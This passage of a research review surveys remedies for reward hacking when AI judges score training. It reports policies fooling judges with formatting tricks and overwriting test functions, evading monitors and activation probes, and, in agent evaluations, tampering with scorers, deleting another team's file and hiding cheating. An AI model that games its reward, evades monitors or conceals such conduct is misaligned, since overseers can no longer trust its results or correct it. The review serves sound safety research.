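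Zhou argues that no way of counting votes can fix this. Suppose every judge responds only to how plausible an answer looks, and accepts more wrong answers when they look more plausible. At low plausibility, three judges might accept 30%, 40% and 50% of wrong answers, and 6% would get past all three. At high plausibility, the rates might be 90%, 95% and 95%, and 81% would get past all three. The panel therefore accepts more wrong answers as training makes them more plausible. The same is true under a majority vote, a weighted sum, or any other rule in which an extra approval never counts against an answer.

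The proof assumes one shared signal. It doesn't apply to a panel in which one member runs the program or solves the problem, because that member's approval needn't rise with plausibility. Panels can still be useful. In Zhou's programming experiment, a panel of three judges accepted 16.4% of wrong programs before any training, compared with 44.5% when the policy's own model was the only judge.

Models trained against a panel have still learned to exploit it, though. When Zhou used the three judges' unanimous verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which played no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Rentschler and Roberts trained a policy that could reason, and it did improve at first. They found that several evaluators gave a smoother reward than one did, but accuracy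 still collapsed late in training while the panel's reward kept rising.

### Making the judge answer first

A judge can rely less on how plausible an answer looks if it solves the problem itself. Zhou first told Qwen3-4B to recompute each answer independently and reject it if in doubt, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. On the same 128 questions, its false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, and its own answers were right 97% of the time. With the same change, Llama-3.1-8B's false-positive rate fell to 3.5%.

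If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the policy's, the judge accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate:

FPR ≤ 1 − (judge's accuracy at solving the problems)

Qwen3-4B solves about 93% of these problems, so independent recomputation should have limited the rate to about 7%. The actual rate was 71.9%, about ten times as high, so the instruction to recompute had not made the judge independent. Seeing the policy's answer apparently biased the judge's calculation towards it.

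The safest version hides the policy's answer until the judge has finished. When Zhou used it as a training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, whereas the ordinary judge ended up accepting 89%. In three further runs with a Gemma policy, the acceptance rate for wrong answers stayed below 1%. The version that leaves the answer in view is less certain to hold up under training, because Zhou tested it only on existing answers.

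Even after a judge has solved the problem itself, it may compare its solution with the wrong text, as Zhao and colleagues suspected large judges of doing. Using a program to match the judge's answer to the policy's avoids that error, but this only works for tasks with a short final answer, which excludes essays and treatment plans.

The method also needs a judge that can solve the task. When judges chose among 16 programs per problem, writing a solution first reduced the gap between pass rate and true quality from 0.378 to 0.227 for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637 because most of its own solutions were wrong.

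In the GSM8K experiment, only the judge could reason before answering, so it was in effect writing an answer key. A developer with such a judge could have it solve every training question once, then score the policy by exact match with those answers. RLAIF is more attractive when the policy is about as capable as the judge or more so, but the limit is looser in that case. The two models may also make the same mistakes, which this check would reward.

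### Paying a critic to find the mistakes

Debate training is meant to help a judge that can't solve the problem itself. In the version that Kenton and colleagues tested, one model acts as both solver and critic. The solver answers a mathematics problem, and the critic reads the solution and argues that it is wrong. A weaker, fixed judge reads the solution and the criticism, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. A convincing wrong answer therefore earns less if the critic can show the judge the error.

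The baseline runs, described earlier, had no critic.

| Training | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% | Holds |
| Reward from the true answers | 77.3% | Roughly level |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on the true answers. The stable accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth also stayed about the same throughout training, while in the baseline it fell steadily.

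Some of this stability could come from slower training. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver. But slower training doesn't obviously explain the higher peak, and early experiments with a critic that didn't learn did no better than the baseline.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The baseline policy exploited this judge sooner. Adding a critique helped, and letting the solver reply helped more, bringing accuracy almost up to that of the standard judge with one critique. But neither side learned to argue honestly. The critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the solver answered in capitals and bold type.

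The critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training teaches players to exploit the judge by default, unless the rules restrict them. They describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections, although the solver's accuracy rose.

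Debate also needs a critic that knows more than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on programming problems and abstract puzzles, without training the models. Debate improved the judge's F1, averaged over right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and gave no benefit in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Kenton and colleagues' results are limited to mathematics. In a dispute about tone or medical priorities, the critic may have no definite error to point to.

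### Revising the rubric

A better judge or a critic can't enforce a criterion that isn't in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues propose adding criteria for what to avoid, but these work only for faults that somebody has thought of. A general check on every sentence, like the one Ryu and colleagues added to the reward, isn't limited to faults that somebody anticipated.

Another approach is to write criteria in response to what the policy does. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, argues that fixed rubrics fail because they don't adapt as the policy finds new evidence and develops new behaviour. If answers about nosebleeds started to recommend aspirin, an evolving rubric could add a criterion against it. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors to rewrite criteria and reweight groups of them, while keeping what the original rubric was meant to require. *RubricArmor*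 (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubric before training starts, so that the policy is never rewarded for exploiting them, but there is less information at that stage about which defects the policy will find.

If the model that revises the rubric during training misses the same faults as the judge, it won't add criteria for them. Changing the rubric also makes the training score harder to interpret, because a drop from one week to the next may mean only that the criteria have become stricter. *MetaRubric* addresses this by having three stronger judges score the policy on separate test questions.

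### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

How well a policy learns depends on more than the judge's accuracy, which many of these remedies aim to improve. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions with rubric rewards. Their standard judge considered one criterion at a time, wrote an explanation and then answered true or false. They changed one part of this procedure at a time and measured the judge's accuracy and the trained policies' test scores.

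| Change to the judge | Judge's accuracy | Trained policies' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each criterion from 0 to 10 | Higher in 3 of 8 settings | Higher in 10 of 16 comparisons |
| Give the verdict before the explanation | Best of three formats in 5 of 8 | Best of three formats in 12 of 16 |
| Judge all the criteria in one call | Lower in 7 of 8 | Lower in 10 of 16 |

The ratings show the mismatch most clearly. With the larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, they were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, yet the policies trained on them scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.2 points. Ratings produce fewer ties. If two answers both fail a criterion but one comes much closer, true-or-false verdicts give them the same score, so GRPO gets no signal from the difference. Ratings of 7 and 3 lead GRPO to reinforce the closer answer, even if neither number is quite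 right.

Giving the verdict before the explanation helped most with the smaller judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken explanation and then follow it, which resembles the argument for discriminative verifiers. This is compatible with Zhou's finding that a judge should work out an answer first, because Zhou's judge reasons about the problem, while a judge explaining its verdict reasons about the response, which gives the response more chance to influence it.

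The differences are small, and AI models supplied both the verdicts treated as correct and the final test scores. GPT-OSS-120B, which scored the trained policies, comes from the same developer as the larger training judge, so it might reward some of the same flaws. Finer ratings could also make exploitation easier in a longer training run, because they can break ties in favor of a confident tone, and GRPO magnifies small differences in ratings.

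## Which changes to the training process limit exploitation?

A developer with a flawed judge can also change how training uses the judge's scores. The standard objective already includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the starting policy. The reasoning is that a judge is most reliable on the kinds of responses it was trained or tested on, which mostly resemble the starting policy's responses.

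### What a KL penalty can do

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty in their reinforcement learning experiments. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward about the same, which widened the gap between them. The penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, much like stopping the run early. The researchers therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments, though they warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

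How well a penalty protects against exploitation also depends on how common very large errors are. The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(score/β), where β is the penalty's strength, and rescales. If the score is quality plus an independent error, this factor splits into exp(quality/β) × exp(error/β), and the first part makes better responses more common regardless of the error. If the errors are also normally distributed, this policy is therefore always better than the starting one.

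But the rescaling is possible only if the average of exp(error/β) is finite. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of huge errors falls more slowly than exponentially, the average is infinite and no best policy exists. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved that a policy can then gain arbitrarily high proxy reward with little KL divergence and no real benefit.

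Suppose, for example, that the share of responses with an error above t is 1/t³. A policy can choose a high threshold, give responses whose error exceeds it slightly more often, and otherwise behave as before.

| Error above | Share before | Share after | Rise in average score | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10⁶ | 10% | over 10 | 1.06 | 10⁴ |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 1% | over 100 | 0.22 | 10⁸ |
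| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.1% | over 1,000 | 0.03 | 10¹² |

The gain in each row is ten times the gain in the row above, with less KL divergence. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how many times more likely a response has become, and that logarithm grows far more slowly than the error. Average quality doesn't change, because the errors are independent of quality.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training would probably never find a response that appears once in 10¹² samples. A judge that scores from 0 to 10 also can't give unlimited reward, so the theorem applies most directly to reward models, whose scores have no fixed maximum. With a bounded judge, a penalty can fail simply because β is too small, as in the run that collapsed into "Thought process:".

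The last column gives the distance that *Correlated Proxies* recommends penalising instead, the chi-squared (χ²) divergence. To calculate it, take how many times likelier each response has become, subtract one, square the result, and average over the starting policy's responses. (For tasks with several steps, the paper compares how often the two policies reach each situation.) The χ² divergence grows from row to row, so a penalty on it would rule these policies out. It also gives a guarantee:

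gain in quality ≥ r × (gain in score) − √(1 − r²) × √χ²

Here r is the correlation between score and quality among the starting policy's responses, and gains in both are measured in standard deviations. For example, if r = 0.8, χ² = 1.21 and the score has risen by 1, then quality has risen by at least 0.8 − 0.66 = 0.14.

But the guarantee is useful only for small changes to the policy. A policy that always gives an answer the starting model gave one time in a hundred has a χ² of 99. With r at 0.8, the last term is about six standard deviations, so the formula no longer rules out a large loss.

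### Stopping before quality falls

If quality rises and then falls, a developer could simply stop at the peak, but the proxy reward doesn't show where that is. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from their geometric picture, in which the proxy and the true reward each point in a direction. The developer must supply θ, the largest angle that might separate the two directions. Training stops when

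(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) × L

where L is the proxy's gain per unit of distance in its steepest direction.

In the square from earlier, the policy moves north-east until it checks facts in every answer, then north along the wall as it increasingly overstates its certainty. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance on the first stretch and 1 on the second. The angle between the proxy and the true reward is 72 degrees, so the threshold is 0.95 × 1.41, or 1.34. The gain drops below this threshold at the wall, so the rule stops training there, where quality is highest on this path. If the developer knew that the angle was at most 40 degrees, the threshold would be 0.91 and training would continue. This would be safe because no true reward within 40 degrees of this proxy decreases along that wall.

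The rule is cautious because it stops training as soon as *any* true reward within the angle could fall. Suppose overstatement actually added half a point to quality, but the developer still allowed for an angle of 72 degrees. Training would stop at the wall with a quality of 1.25 and miss the 1.5 available in the corner.

In Karwowski and colleagues' small artificial environments, the rule prevented the fall in every case, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. The rule may give no protection if the developer's θ is too low.

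For a language model, developers would have to estimate θ from expert judgements of quality or from assumptions about how the judge learned. The rule also needs the distance between policies, which takes a lot of computation to estimate in large environments. A developer with enough expert judgements to estimate θ might do better to use them to score the checkpoints directly.

### Limiting the reward for very high scores

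*Reward shaping* changes the score before the update uses it. Fu and colleagues proposed a version for reward models in 2025, which subtracts the score of a reference response and passes the difference through an S-shaped function:

shaped reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

A response that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. One that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88, one that scores 4 higher gets 0.98, and one that scores 8 higher gets 0.9997. The policy therefore gains a lot by becoming somewhat better than the reference, but almost nothing by going from 4 points above it to 8, where the scores are more likely to be wrong. Because the reward can't exceed 1, the unlimited gains in the heavy-tailed example are also impossible.

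Reward shaping doesn't change which response scores highest, and GRPO can cancel its effect. Suppose three ordinary responses score 2 points above the reference and one trick scores 8 above it. GRPO gives the trick an advantage of +1.73 with or without shaping, because dividing by the standard deviation restores the difference that shaping shrank. Shaping also doesn't help when a verifier gives only a yes or a no.

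### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep the policy where the judge is accurate, even if that is far from the starting point. It argues that exploits often lie on sharp peaks of the reward. For example, a judge may accept a wrong answer only when its brackets are arranged in a particular way. If similar responses have similar quality, a large jump in score between them suggests that the judge has made a mistake.

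The method subtracts a penalty for steepness:

E[r] − γ × ‖gradient‖²

The gradient shows how the average reward changes with the network's weights, and its length measures how steep the reward is at the current weights. The trainer finds the direction in which the slope becomes gentler by calculating the gradient, moving the weights slightly along it, and recalculating it for the same responses. In one set-up, this increased the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it takes to generate the responses.

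Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. These are the policies' true accuracies:

| Training | 0.5B policy, AI judge | 1.5B policy, AI judge | 0.5B policy, fixed rules | 1.5B policy, fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
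| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, the policy fooled the AI judge with extra brackets and new HTML tags. The gradient grew longer as this began, so its length might serve as a warning. The KL penalty kept the larger policy from collapsing, so it can be useful even if it works only like early stopping. With the AI judge, the gradient penalty scored 12 to 17 points higher than a KL penalty. It also added about three to four points under fixed rules, so a small part of its benefit may be unrelated to fooling the judge.

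When the reward model was trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences, a 3-billion-parameter policy beat reference answers 59.2% of the time with the gradient penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. GPT-4.1 Nano also judged these comparisons, so they wouldn't reveal a bias that the reward model had learned from it.

*Reference resets* have a similar effect but don't require the trainer to calculate steepness. The trainer keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the frozen reference model with the current policy. With resets, a one-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote summaries that beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, up from 62.2% with a fixed reference model. The largest Qwen2.5 model tested did not benefit, scoring 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without them.

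A judge that consistently prefers a warm tone may overrate a wide range of responses, and avoiding sharp peaks in the score wouldn't keep the policy out of that range. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even favour "flat but incorrect" regions, though they didn't see this happen. Their theory also assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses discrete tokens.

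### Penalising or discarding flagged responses

A developer who has a detector of exploitation can use what it flags to adjust training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) call such a detector a *monitor* in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. In their main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote programs and received 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for passing the tests. The model could exploit this reward by replacing the function that ran the tests.

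Suppose a group of four responses contains one exploit, one correct program and two honest failures. The monitor can leave the exploit alone, discard it, or subtract 3 points from its reward. The GRPO advantages are then:

| Treatment of the exploit | Exploit | Correct program | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Discarded | none | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| Penalised | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

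Penalizing a flagged output pushes the policy away from the exploit, while discarding it only stops the exploit from being rewarded. In earlier runs with the same model and loophole, penalties suppressed exploitation more reliably. Even with a perfect monitor, discarding allowed a slight rise in exploitation, because the policy kept learning related habits, such as replacing the test function in programs that were already correct. But when a monitor often flagged honest work, penalties harmed the policy's programming somewhat more than discarding did.

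In *inoculation prompting*, the developer instructs the policy to exploit loopholes during training and removes that instruction afterwards, so that the policy might learn to exploit when asked rather than as a general habit. This method needs no monitor. In the same coding task, it gave only partial protection, which varied widely between runs, and the prompt that protected best also reduced programming ability the most.

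### A monitor is another judge to exploit

As described earlier, a policy can learn to hide its intentions from a monitor that reads its reasoning if the monitor's verdict affects the reward. Wong and colleagues tested two monitors that do not read the written reasoning: a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that read the programs. With a simple penalty, most of the ten runs for each monitor still ended in exploitation.

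The policy learned to make its exploits look innocent to the AI monitor. Explanations followed the code in 29% of exploits, compared with 5% in runs without a monitor, and labelled printouts of test cases appeared in 21%, compared with 5%. The policy first evaded the probe by using exploits that the probe already missed. After exploitation had become common, the policy's activations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores.

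To separate accuracy from exploitability, Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy worked better than the real ones, even when their measured accuracy was as high. Under this monitor, an exploit earns 3.5 points but has a 90% chance of a 3-point penalty, so it averages 0.8 points. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and averages 1.55 points before penalties, or 1.25 after false alarms. Exploiting therefore earns less than trying honestly, and the policy can't change that because random mistakes have no pattern to learn.

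A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of its accuracy during training. Four AI monitors had similar accuracy on a fixed test, but the more capable ones tended to lose less of it during training. Letting a monitor reason first helped one model and harmed another. Adding a second monitor wouldn't have solved the problem. When the training monitor's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three monitors not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. This resembles Zhou's finding that errors that fool one judge often fool others.

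Weak or infrequent penalties failed to stop exploitation, so the policy didn't need to learn evasion. Stronger penalties suppressed exploitation better but gave the policy more incentive to fool the monitor. In the strongest setting, the penalty rose with the monitor's score and had twice the weight of a correct answer, and 40% of runs degenerated into giving only wrong answers. When the monitor was a probe, discarding flagged responses avoided the shift in activations, although the policy could still use exploits that the probe missed. Discarding responses had no advantage with AI monitors.

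Training on easier problems also reduced exploitation. Without a monitor, every run on hard problems ended in exploitation, compared with 60% of runs on easy problems, where it began an average of 70 steps later. Lyu and colleagues had also found that policies exploited verifiers more on hard problems.

Wong and colleagues recommend using a capable AI monitor, setting it to catch most exploits even if this causes more false alarms, including easier problems, and, when the monitor is a probe, discarding flagged responses instead of penalising them. They tried this on two other tasks, one where the policy could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis and another where it could make a biography more detailed by inventing facts.

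| Task | Monitor | Fall in exploitation, compared with no monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | 22.4 points |
| Medical chat | AI monitor | 23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | 9 points |
| Biographies | AI monitor | 86.2 points |

In both medical results, exploitation fell to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. The simple AI monitor had not reduced exploitation in the biographies, so the monitor's design clearly mattered. But the advice did not always help, since easier problems and discarding slightly increased exploitation with the biography probe. Every experiment used the same 4-billion-parameter model and a loophole that the researchers understood in advance, which makes a monitor much easier to design.

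### Why some outside information is necessary

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a method using only the training record, including the verifier's verdicts, cannot guarantee a reduction in the wrong answers the verifier accepts without also losing correct ones. For example, if a verifier checks only the last two digits of an answer, two answer keys that differ only in earlier digits would produce identical training records. A method that uses only the record must make the same changes under both keys, so a change that removes errors under one key can remove correct answers under the other.

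The same limit applies to regularisation, as Moya and colleagues note. In one of their small artificial experiments, gradient regularisation did not stop the probability of accepted errors from rising. Such methods may still work, but they depend on an assumption about the errors, for example that exploits lie on sharp peaks.

Moya and colleagues propose adding *audits*, reliable checks of whether some of the accepted responses are correct. They aim for *selective control*, which means making accepted errors rarer without making correct responses rarer. Their method first finds the change to the weights that most reduces the probability of the audited errors. It then removes the part of that change that would affect how often the verifier accepts a response. If 40% of all responses are correct and accepted, and 50% are wrong and accepted, then cutting the wrong ones to 45% while keeping total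 acceptance at 90% must raise the correct ones to 45%.

One test of auditing used a model with half a billion parameters that had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and a hint in the prompt gave those two correctly but the others wrongly. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted response raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

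These results are impressive, but the task was easy to audit and contained one obvious exploit. The theory also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but the mathematics checkers described earlier often do. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses could also be very expensive. A run of 400 steps with 256 responses per step, four-fifths of them accepted, would need about 20,000 audits. If the auditor is another AI model, the policy may learn to exploit that too.

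### How often current models cheat

In recent tests, some finished models still cheat often, while others rarely do. The AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, with a reward-hacking benchmark that covers 20 models. A model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheats as an agent, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

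| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The rate for Gemini 4 Neon comes from the tracker, and the others appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The rates for the two Google models differ by almost 55 points, so the developer's name alone doesn't reliably indicate a model's rate.

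The UK's AI Security Institute had tested five earlier models on cybersecurity tasks in July. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The cheating included attempts to search for answers online and attack systems outside the task. The two sets of rates are not comparable because the tasks and definitions of cheating differ.

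The institute thinks cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, not only on the model's ability. The large differences in Gray Swan's results fit that view, but they can't show which training methods were responsible, since the models differ in many other ways. Both tests also measure agents' behavior on set tasks after training, so a low cheating rate doesn't show that a model never exploited its judge during training.
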